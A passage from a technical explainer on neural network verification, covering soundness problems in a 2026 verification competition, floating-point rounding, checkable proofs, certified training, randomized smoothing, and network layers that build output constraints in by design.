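SobolBox, another entry, samples the network at many points, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition credited 204 of them and penalized SobolBox twice.

The scoring rule can even reward this. If a tool thinks that a property holds with probability p, answering "holds" gains

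10p − 150(1 − p)

points on average, provided that someone detects every mistake. This is positive whenever p is above 93.75%. If some mistakes go undetected, guessing pays at even lower probabilities. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a tool is sound.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks in the competition test soundness more directly. The first, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Edoardo Manino generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, with up to 100 variables each, so the correct verdicts are known in advance. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties, and CORA received one.

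The second benchmark, a new version of SoundnessBench, has 60 problems. It uses Zhou and colleagues' approach of planting counterexamples that gradient searches are unlikely to find. SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexamples, PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. PyRAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN also proved 14 properties each.

NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track, even though its team proposed the benchmark. α,β-CROWN decided more of these problems than any other tool, but the penalty left it with 440 points, behind Vibecheck's 530.

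Such tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out, since a verifier may be right on every planted counterexample and wrong on a different kind of network. The same is true of a check built into ACT, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values of its units with the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, but even if all the values lie inside, the bounds may still be wrong for other inputs.

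### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without programming errors can give a wrong verdict because of rounding. Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers it can represent near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again.

This is enough to make a correct proof useless. Consider a network that computes

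h(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸), with x between 0.5 and 1.

In real arithmetic, the two large constants cancel, so h(x) is 1 − x, which is never above 0.5. A computer evaluating the formula from the inside out in 32-bit arithmetic first rounds x + 10⁸ to 10⁸. The difference in the brackets is then 0, so the program returns 1 for every allowed x, which violates the property even though the proof is valid for the formula.

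Trained networks rarely contain such constants, and rounding usually changes their outputs only slightly. Rounding can still change the verdict if the largest output is very close to the limit. The result may also vary between computers, because they may add numbers in different orders, which can change a rounded sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 gives 1. An attacker could build a network that exploits such effects. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* cites work on how numerical errors can compromise a verifier's soundness.

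A verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. A simple remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one, but this takes extra time. PyRAT's developers say that the verifier accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't say this about graphics processors, which it uses for larger networks.

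The organisers had to change how they check counterexamples because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met every condition to within a small tolerance. For example, the output of the network ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) never exceeds 2 when x and y are both between −1 and 1. The point (1.00001, 0) lies just outside that range and gives 2.00002. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it would have been accepted as a counterexample even though the property is true.

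In 2026, an input that a tool submitted as a counterexample had to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program and compared the output with the specification. If the output clearly met the conditions for a counterexample, the tool that submitted it got its points, and every tool that had answered "holds" got a penalty. If the output missed those conditions by no more than 0.0001, the submitting tool still got its points, but the tools that had answered "holds" got no penalty.

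The point (1, 0) is such a borderline case, since its output is exactly 2. A tool that reported it as a counterexample and a tool that proved the property would each earn 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but the reference program also computes with rounded numbers, so it can't determine the exact output.

Engineers also often round the weights after training, storing each in only 8 bits to save memory. A proof about the original weights doesn't cover the rounded network. Tumlin and colleagues address this by letting the weights vary within a range while the verifier computes its bounds.

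In a test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, the method proved that the label stays the same for 69 of 100 images when all the weights in one layer can vary by 0.2% of that layer's range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. An earlier method proved this for 13. The proof covers rounded weights but not the rounded arithmetic that a compressed network may also use.

### Proofs that another program can check

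*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes verifying the verifier as infeasible because such programs are so complex. Instead, the verifier can write a proof of each "holds" verdict, as Marabou can. The user then has to trust only the much simpler program that checks the proof.

Besides the tree of case splits, such a proof includes lemmas that justify the steps where the verifier used a ReLU to tighten a bound.

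The proof that the small network's output never reaches 2.1 needs two lemmas, one for each ReLU, showing that it must be active. Each lemma combines a linear calculation with a rule about ReLUs. The contradiction that follows uses only linear constraints, so a list of multipliers is enough to justify it. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare numbers, and confirm that the verifier applied each rule correctly.

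A verifier records every lemma it derives because it can't determine in advance which ones it will need. In this example, it might also have derived that y is at most 0.9, which follows from an output of at least 2.1 but isn't used to reach the contradiction. On large problems, such unused lemmas take up much of the proof.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes a method that removes unnecessary lemmas from a proof by working backwards. The method starts from a contradiction, lists the bounds used to derive it, and finds the lemmas that established those bounds. It then does the same for each of those lemmas, and any lemma it never reaches can be removed. A second step looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need.

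With the best version of the method, proofs became 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking them took 30% to 88% less time. Verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

A checked proof rules out the most worrying kind of fault, in which a verifier wrongly reports "holds" because of a bug in its search. The proof still depends on a correct translation of the network into equations, and if those equations use real numbers, it doesn't cover rounding in the running program.

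Only a few verifiers can produce such proofs so far, and the competition doesn't require them. Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. Under that requirement, each of ACT's 200 answers about the vision transformers would count only if ACT also supplied a proof for it.

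## Choosing and training networks that are easier to certify

The verifiers in the competition receive a finished network and cannot change it. Developers who know they will need a proof later can design or train the network to make that proof easier. How well this works helps show whether verification is hard because of the nature of neural networks or because of how people usually train them.

### Training on a bound

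The small network belongs to the family

fₜ(x, y) = ReLU(x + t·y) + ReLU(x − t·y)

with t between 0 and 1. On the square from −1 to 1, the largest output is 2 for every t, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2 + 2t. The original network has t = 1. If the training data come from that network, lowering t makes the fit worse and the bound better:

| t | Largest output | Interval bound | Average squared error |
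|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.083 |

At t = 0 the network computes 2·ReLU(x), and interval arithmetic proves the limit of 2 without any splits. Adding the interval bound to the training loss would push t towards 0. The true maximum is the same for every t, so the only benefit of the poorer fit is an easier proof.

Certified training applies this idea to classifiers. It computes bounds on the scores over the whole box of allowed changes to each training image, and uses the loss for the worst scores those bounds permit. Ordinary training uses the loss at the image itself, and adversarial training uses the loss at the worst nearby input that PGD finds.

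Suppose there are two labels, and let m be the margin by which the right label's score exceeds the other. A common loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If the margin is 2 at the image, 0.5 at the input found by PGD, and guaranteed by interval arithmetic to be at least −1 throughout the box, the corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31. The worst loss in the box is therefore between 0.47, the lower bound that adversarial training minimizes, and 1.31, the upper bound that certified training minimizes.

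Interval bounds on an untrained deep network are so wide that training on them directly tends to fail. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the first successful version of this training started with a perturbation distance of zero and raised it gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. Better starting weights later shortened this phase.

### Why loose bounds can train better

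Tighter bounds exaggerate the worst case less, so one might expect them to produce better networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) collects the best published certified accuracy for several methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust at a stated distance.

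On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, training on interval bounds reached 56.2% at a distance of 2/255, while CROWN-IBP, which computes the final scores with the tighter CROWN bounds, reached 54.0%. On TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs and 200 classes, CROWN-IBP did better, with 22.1% compared with 19.8% for interval bounds. Tighter bounds can therefore help training, but they have helped much less than one would expect from their precision.

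Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations. The first is that tighter bounds can change abruptly. CROWN gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU a slope of 1 if the upper end of its input range is further from zero than the lower end, and 0 otherwise. The lower bound on the output is therefore −1 for an input range from −1 to 1.01, but 0 for a range from −1.01 to 1. A tiny change in the weights can thus make the bound jump by 1, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump in advance. With interval bounds, the lower bound is 0 in both cases and the upper bound moves smoothly from 1.01 to 1.

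The second explanation is that training on interval bounds makes those bounds tight for the resulting network, as lowering t did for the small network. Training on other relaxations doesn't have this effect.

The drawback is that such networks fit the data poorly. Recent methods therefore mix the adversarial and certified losses. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimizes

α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

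Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only over a small box around the input that PGD found. For MTL-IBP, De Palma gives the certified loss a weight of 0.4% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. A weight of 0.4% can matter because interval bounds on a deep network are often very wide, which makes the certified loss very large.

With α = 0.01, the mixed loss in the example above is 0.48, which may be less than the true worst-case loss. A low mixed loss therefore doesn't prove that the network satisfies the property, and a verifier has to check the network after training, usually by branch and bound.

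### What the 2026 networks achieve

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for a benchmark in the 2026 competition. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more units per layer. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Images and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
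|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. About a third of the CIFAR-10 images have no certificate at a distance of 2/255, even though a change of that size in every colour value is hard to see.

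Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these used about 35 days of running time. The time-outs also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out is robust, its true robust accuracy is 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower one. So the wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

The competition used only 60 of these checks, and Kaulen deliberately included many hard ones. Eighteen had timed out, and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 undecided, but that is a poor guide to how it does on a typical image, since it had decided 95% of the full set.

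### The same architecture without certified training

De Palma trained CNN-7 networks on adversarial examples and compared them with certified networks of the same architecture. An ordinarily trained network would make a poor comparison because small attacks change its answer on most images, so there is little robustness to prove. In the table below, "correct under attack" is the share of images that the network still classified correctly under AutoAttack. The last column covers only the first 500 test images because checking the adversarially trained networks took so much computation.

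| Images and distance | Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

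In the first pair, both networks have the same inputs, layers and units, but the verifier certified more than 50 times as many images for one as for the other. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the particular weights that training produces.

Certified training does not seem to make networks more robust than adversarial training does. In all three pairs, the adversarially trained network withstood the attacks slightly more often. It may be more robust, but nobody can prove it. Certified training adds the proof, but at 8/255 it lowers standard accuracy by 23 percentage points.

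### Teachers and tuning

De Palma's certified networks also learned from the adversarially trained ones through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The training loss includes the squared distance between the student's values in the last hidden layer and the teacher's. To cover the whole box of allowed changes, the loss uses a mixture of the student's values at the attacked input and the interval bounds on those values.

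On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. At 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved. A teacher without adversarial training helped less, even though such teachers usually have higher standard accuracy.

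Melis and colleagues use the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden layer. Their student is trained to reproduce, from an attacked image, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered image. A separate loss term trains the student on interval bounds. With the same set-up for both methods, this gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than imitating the hidden layer.

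Careful tuning can matter as much as a new method. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, Kaulen's CNN-7, trained with MTL-IBP and no teacher, has higher standard accuracy than De Palma's student (83.5% vs. 81.6%) and higher certified accuracy (66.0% vs. 64.6%). Kaulen's longer time limit may explain part of the gap in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, De Palma's student has higher standard accuracy, and certified accuracy is almost equal.

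Training methods are also hard to compare because each can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse. If one network has 80% standard and 63% certified accuracy and another has 78% and 65%, neither is better overall. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* therefore compares methods by their Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results for which no other setting raises one accuracy without lowering the other.

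The paper used an automated search for good settings and found that earlier publications had often tuned their methods badly. It concludes that recent progress was much smaller than those publications suggested, especially for larger distances. No method was best everywhere, but SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

Published figures are probably also a little optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, as De Palma did.

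### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base network, without needing bounds on that network. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input variable in each copy, runs the base network on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

Let p₁ be a lower limit on the winning label's share of all possible noisy copies, and p₂ an upper limit on the share of any other label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same for every change to the input whose Euclidean (straight-line) length is below

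R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. People usually set p₂ = 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁).

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r too. The winning label loses the most votes if the base network's boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the move. The label's share then falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), which reaches one half exactly when r = R. With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 99%, R is 0.58.

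Nobody can compute the exact share for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which comes only from the random noise that the tester draws. Unlike a test on random inputs, a correct certificate covers every change within the radius, including one that an attacker picks.

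The base network can be any size, because the method only needs to run it. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images they checked from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. But if each run takes a millisecond, the 100,000 runs needed to certify one image take 100 seconds. Classifying an image without certifying it takes fewer runs, but still many. The certificate applies only to the vote, so anyone who deploys the base network alone has no guarantee.

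More samples hardly increase the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 samples give a radius of at most 3.8σ, and a million give 4.3σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image from the base network.

This becomes a problem in high dimensions if every variable may change. Changing each of d variables by ε produces a total change of Euclidean length ε·√d. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, this length is 1.7, so σ must be at least 0.46. For an image with 150,528 values, it is 12.2, so σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. No classifier could recognise much in an image with that much noise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in 2020 that a broad class of other noise distributions has the same problem.

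### Networks with a bounded rate of change

If there is a known limit on how fast a network's scores can change, a label can be certified by running the network once. Suppose that no score can change by more than the largest change in any input variable. If the top label leads by a margin m, changing each input variable by at most δ can shrink the lead by at most 2δ, so the label stays the same for every δ below m/2.

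Computing the rate of change of an ordinary network is hard, but developers can build networks that keep within a limit from the start. One way is to require that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most 1, so that no layer can magnify a change. Halving every weight of the small network meets this requirement and turns it into f/4, whose output changes by at most half as much as its input. The rule allows twice that, so the network uses only half of the slope it permits, and such losses accumulate in a deep network.

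Special units reduce this waste. If two numbers each change by at most some amount, their maximum also changes by at most that amount. A ReLU network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for which a layer-by-layer calculation gives a bound three times as large. SortNet, the best-performing architecture of this kind, avoids this overestimate by sorting the values that enter a unit before combining them.

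In De Palma's comparison, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.4% compared with 35.5% for the best ReLU network, and the two have almost the same standard accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.9%, compared with 64.6% for the best ReLU network, and its standard accuracy is 14 points lower. On TinyImageNet, it is well behind on both measures. The limit on how quickly SortNet's output can change applies everywhere, even where the data require rapid change. This may explain why SortNet does relatively better when the certificates must cover large distances anyway.

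### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network, such as the small network, is one whose slope never decreases along any line. A ReLU network is input-convex if all its weights after the first layer are zero or positive.

Proving that the output of such a network never falls below a limit is easy. Minimizing the network's output pushes every ReLU's output down, so requiring each ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least its input is enough to represent the ReLU exactly. Both conditions are linear, so one linear program finds the minimum without case splits, however many inputs the network has.

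An upper limit is harder to prove. The largest output on a box always occurs at a corner, so the small network needs four runs, one per corner, which give 2, 2, 0 and 0. A network with five inputs needs 32 runs, and a network for scanned digits with 784 inputs needs 2⁷⁸⁴.

Computing the rate of change is also slow in high dimensions if one measures the largest change in any variable. Froese and colleagues showed that it takes only polynomial time if one instead adds up the changes in all the variables. It is then enough to check each variable in both directions, which makes 1,568 directions for the digit.

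A convex function can have a valley but cannot rise to a peak and then fall, so a convex network cannot represent 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which peaks at zero. Giving a classifier one convex score per label restores the flexibility, but local robustness then depends on the difference between two convex scores. Any function made of finitely many linear pieces can be written as such a difference, so verification is as hard as before.

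### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes a list of linear functions, takes the smallest value in each of several groups, and returns the largest of those values. This form can represent every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

The output exceeds a limit c only if all the functions in some group exceed c. Checking this takes one linear program per group, so 64 groups need 64 linear programs, even with thousands of inputs. The small network equals the largest of 0, x + y, x − y and 2x, so it has four groups of one function each.

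For the output to fall below c, at least one function in every group must be below c. Deciding whether any input achieves this has the structure of a 3-SAT problem with one clause per group, and is NP-hard in general. With only two input variables, however, 64 functions divide the plane into at most 2,081 parts according to which of them are below c, so a verifier can check every part.

These networks can be extremely large for what they compute. The competition's largest has 67 million weights, many of them zero, but represents only 64 groups and 64 linear functions of two inputs. Part of its size comes from converting it to a standard format. A more basic problem is that deep networks can create many linear pieces with few ReLUs. Applying the tent function 20 times takes 40 ReLUs, while a lattice network would need more than a million linear functions to do the same.

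The benchmark's developer generated the competition's lattice networks at random, so the verifiers' success on them doesn't show how well such networks fit real data.

### What the certificates cover

Nearly all of these certificates concern local robustness. A certified accuracy of 66% at 2/255 doesn't cover a rotated photograph or one taken in fog. De Palma also warns that it may not carry over to images that differ strongly from the test set. Each new image has to be checked separately, and branch and bound is too slow to do this in real time. For an image without a known label, the certificate shows only that small changes don't affect the answer, which may still be wrong.

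Certified training could in principle use any property whose violation a program can bound. Most of the exceptions so far come from control problems with few inputs. One competition benchmark uses a simulated drone's controller and stability function, which were trained for verification. The stability function acts like a measure of energy, and the property is that its value keeps falling as the drone moves. The network has six inputs and 275 weights. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12.

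Another benchmark covers control tasks with two to six variables and requires that a controller that starts in a state marked safe always stays in such states. This property applies to the whole range of states instead of a small neighbourhood. α,β-CROWN proved it for six of the 12 networks and found counterexamples for the other six.

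## Building the constraint into the network

For some properties, developers can design the network's last step so that no setting of the weights can violate the property. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that guarantees are hard to get. The proof concerns only the last step, so it holds however many inputs, layers and weights come before it.

### Outputs that cannot leave their range

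Most classifiers already have a guarantee of this kind. They turn their scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

The pᵢ are all positive and add up to 1, whatever the scores are. Similarly, a + (b − a)·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, always lies between a and b, and min(2, z) never exceeds 2.

A constraint that applies only to certain inputs is not much harder to build in. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A few lines of code around the network could check for this situation and, when it occurs, remove "clear of conflict" from the choices. The property would then hold for any network, without the proof that took Reluplex hours.

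However, the wrapper would not change the network's output when an intruder is just outside the set. The ten ACAS Xu properties also serve as spot checks of how well the networks learned their task, and a property stops providing that evidence once a wrapper enforces it.

Clipping can also slow down training. Suppose the right output is 1.5 and the network produces 3 before clipping. The clipped output is 2, which is too high, but a slightly smaller value would still be clipped to 2, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this example. The scaled sigmoid never has a gradient of exactly zero, but it can only approach the ends of its range, not reach them.

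### Moving the output to an allowed point

Many constraints link several outputs, such as the speed and turning rate of a robot. If they are linear, one can write them as

A(x)·y ≤ b(x)

where y is the list of outputs. The matrix A(x) and the list of limits b(x) may depend on the input x, but they don't depend on the network's weights. A projection layer takes the output ŷ that the network proposes and moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For a single inequality a·y ≤ b, this point is

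y = ŷ − a · max(0, a·ŷ − b) / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. If ŷ already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and nothing changes.

*HardNet*, by Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan, gives an example with two outputs and the rule that y₁ must be at least x·y₂. In the form above, a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1 the network's raw output is (3, 5), which breaks the rule by 2. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). At x = 2 the same raw output would break the rule by 7, and the layer would return (4.4, 2.2). At x = 0.5 it would satisfy the rule, so the layer would leave it unchanged.

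With several inequalities, there is usually no simple formula for the nearest allowed point. HardNet therefore uses a different allowed point that has a simple formula. It sets each quantity that violates its limit to exactly that limit and leaves the other constrained quantities unchanged. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, and the network's initial output is (2, 0.5). The nearest allowed point is (1, 0.5), but HardNet returns (1, 1.5) because that keeps the sum at 2.5.

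This is possible only if no constraint is a combination of the others. There can therefore be no more constraints than outputs, although each constraint may have both a lower and an upper limit.

A constraint could also make a network useless. For example, a network that always returns 0 never exceeds 2, but it can't learn anything from data. Min and Azizan proved that HardNet avoids this problem. If a function satisfies the constraints and ordinary networks can approximate it as closely as we like, then networks with the HardNet layer can too. This is because a proposal close to an allowed point can break the constraints only slightly, so the layer moves it only slightly. The theorem requires A(x) to change continuously with x over a bounded set of inputs. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

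The table compares HardNet with the same kind of network trained with a penalty for violations. For the second task, it reports the largest violation in each problem, averaged over the problems. For the third, it reports the sum of the violations along the robot's path. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Task | Method | Largest violation | Quality | Time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
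| Learn a function from 50 points | penalty | 3.70 | squared error 2.36 | 0.15 ms |
| | HardNet | 0 | squared error 0.16 | 0.88 ms |
| Solve optimization problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints | penalty | 0.4 | objective −13.13 | 0.37 ms |
| | HardNet | 0 | objective −14.10 | 6.69 ms |
| Steer a robot past two obstacles | penalty | 6.92 | cost 480 | 0.22 ms |
| | HardNet | 0 | cost 519 | 2.71 ms |

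In the first task, all the training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, but the test covered −2 to 2. The constraints gave HardNet information about the function where it had no data, which helps explain its much smaller error. In the second task, a conventional solver reached −14.28 but took 1.2 seconds. In the third, the penalty-trained controller had a lower cost than HardNet but broke the safety rules. A standard safe controller, which solves a small optimization problem at every step, had a cost of 948. Training HardNet took between 1.5 and 17 times as long as training with penalties.

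### More constraints than outputs

A robot with two controls may have to avoid three obstacles while keeping within limits on its position and speed, which is more constraints than HardNet allows. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the nearest allowed point by a series of approximations, which works for any number of linear constraints and for many other convex sets.

The method splits the constraints into two groups that are easy to satisfy separately. For an inequality such as y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 3, it introduces an extra variable s, with the equation s = y₁ + 2y₂ and the limit s ≤ 3. The equations together describe a flat set and the limits describe a box, and projecting onto either is quick. The layer alternates between the two projections, applying a correction after each round so that the points converge to the nearest point in both sets. It stops after a fixed number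 of rounds and returns a point from the flat set. Required equations therefore hold exactly, apart from rounding, but inequalities hold only to within a small tolerance.

In the largest comparison, each problem had 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. Πnet took 0.28 seconds on 1,024 such problems, while a conventional solver took about three hours. Πnet solved most of them to within 5% of the best objective, with constraint violations below 0.001. DC3, an older method that trains with penalties and then corrects the output by gradient steps, took 0.025 seconds, but Grontas and colleagues judged its violations too large for any practical use. On a small control problem, they trained the same network with penalties alone. The penalties enforced the constraints only when weighted heavily, which made the solutions worse.

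In another test, they attached the layer to a network that plans a vehicle's route from a map of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Verifiers already fail to resolve many robustness queries for networks with 3,072 inputs, and this network has about a million. The layer works only on the outputs, so the number of inputs doesn't affect it.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also allows any number of linear constraints, but its layer satisfies them exactly. Suppose the allowed set is a triangle and the network outputs a point outside it. The nearest allowed point is on an edge or at a corner. CAffNet projects the output onto the line through each edge and adds the three corners, where these lines meet, which gives six candidates. It discards any outside the triangle and returns the nearest of the rest. A second network can also shift a candidate along its edge if another point there suits the task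 better.

In general, CAffNet tries every combination of constraints whose size is at most the number of outputs. With 10 outputs and 40 constraints, that would be about 1.2 billion combinations. This search is exponential in the same way as the search over ReLUs, but it is avoidable because standard polynomial-time methods can find the nearest point that satisfies such constraints.

Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on optimization problems with five variables, three equations and five inequalities:

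| Method | Largest violation of an equation | Objective | Time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty training | 0.027 | −0.176 | 1.2 ms |
| HardNet with a penalty | 0.014 | −0.318 | 1.8 ms |
| CAffNet | 0 | −0.343 | 1,298 ms |
| Conventional solver | 0 | −0.349 | 25,707 ms |

HardNet failed here because the problems have more constraints than outputs, a case its proof excludes. CAffNet was about 1,100 times slower than the penalty-trained network. A version of CAffNet that tries fewer combinations gave the same results in 714 ms.

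In a second test, a robot had to reach a goal past three obstacles. CAffNet violated no constraints, but its value on the control objective, where lower is better, was about twice that of the penalty-trained controller, which collided with obstacles. Zhao and colleagues also trained a network without the layer and added it afterwards. The robot then got stuck near an obstacle, presumably because the network had never learned to produce outputs that still work after correction.

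### Curved constraints

A robot's position after a step depends on the cosine of its heading, so a planned route has to satisfy non-linear equations. HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues, replaces each constraint with a linear approximation at the current point, moves towards satisfying that approximation, and repeats.

Take a single output y with the constraint y² ≤ 1, and suppose the network proposes 2. At each step, HardNet++ subtracts

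(slope · violation) / (slope² + ε)

where the slope is 2y and the violation is y² − 1. The small number ε prevents overly long steps. With ε = 0.3, the value used in the paper's experiment, the output goes from 2 to 1.264, 1.038 and 1.003. It gets as close to 1 as one likes but never reaches it. If a violation of 0.003 matters, developers can aim for a slightly stricter limit.

Goertzen and colleagues proved that the violations shrink exponentially with the number of steps, under three conditions. The constraints must not change too steeply, the slope of the total violation must not change too abruptly, and that slope must never be zero while a violation remains. The last condition fails if the constraint is y² ≥ 1 and the proposal is 0, because the slope there is zero and the output never moves. A route through the exact centre of an obstacle can cause the same problem, although the slope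 is nonzero for routes slightly to one side.

Their experiment used a robot that plans ten steps ahead around an oval obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. These are the results for 100 random starting positions:

| | Penalty training | HardNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the best cost | 24.8% | 1.4% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.209 | 0.058 |
| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.109 | 0.010 |
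| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.045 | 0.006 |

HardNet++ took 500 steps for each output. Goertzen and colleagues don't report running times, but they name reducing the computation each step needs as future work.

### Constraints with "or" and "if"

The allowed set can also consist of separate pieces. If an output must be at least 2 or at most −2, the nearest allowed value to 1.9 is 2, the nearest to −1.9 is −2, and 0 is equally far from both. MultiplexNet, by Hoernle and colleagues, gives each piece its own branch. Here, one branch returns g(z) + 2 and the other returns −g(−z) − 2, where g is never negative. The network learns which branch to use, and either branch gives an allowed output.

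One test of MultiplexNet used photographs from 100 classes in 20 groups, such as trees. The constraint required the network to clearly favour one group, for example by giving it a probability of at least 95%. An ordinary network met the constraint on 83.8% of the images, a network trained with a penalty on 85.8%, and MultiplexNet on all of them. MultiplexNet named the right group for 85.4% of the images and the right class for 74.4%, compared with 84.3% and 75.3% for the network trained with a penalty. So although MultiplexNet always met the constraint, it still favoured the wrong group on about one image in seven.

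A formula may need very many branches. Thirty "this or that" conditions that must all hold can produce 2³⁰ branches, or about a billion.

MultiplexNet also can't enforce a constraint that depends on the input, according to Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*. Their own method handles rules of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies C". An example is that a bank must refuse a loan to anyone with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history. DeepSaDe repeats the following steps during training:

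1. Use interval arithmetic to bound the values that can enter the last layer.
2. Pass the inputs that the rule mentions, here the salary and credit history, directly to the last layer as well.
3. Choose weights for the last layer that satisfy the rule for every combination of values within those bounds. If a few quick guesses fail, a logical solver searches for such weights and also tries to fit as many training examples as possible.
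4. Save the network if it is the best so far, then improve the earlier layers by ordinary gradient steps.

Step 4 changes the bounds, so the rule may no longer hold until the solver has adjusted the last layer again. The guarantee therefore applies only to the saved weights. DeepSaDe in effect produces a proof during training. By default, the proof covers only inputs within the range of the training data. The bounds also include values that no real input produces, which may force the solver to reject good weights.

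Goyal and colleagues compared DeepSaDe with penalty training. They also used Marabou to look for counterexamples within a small distance of each example in the data.

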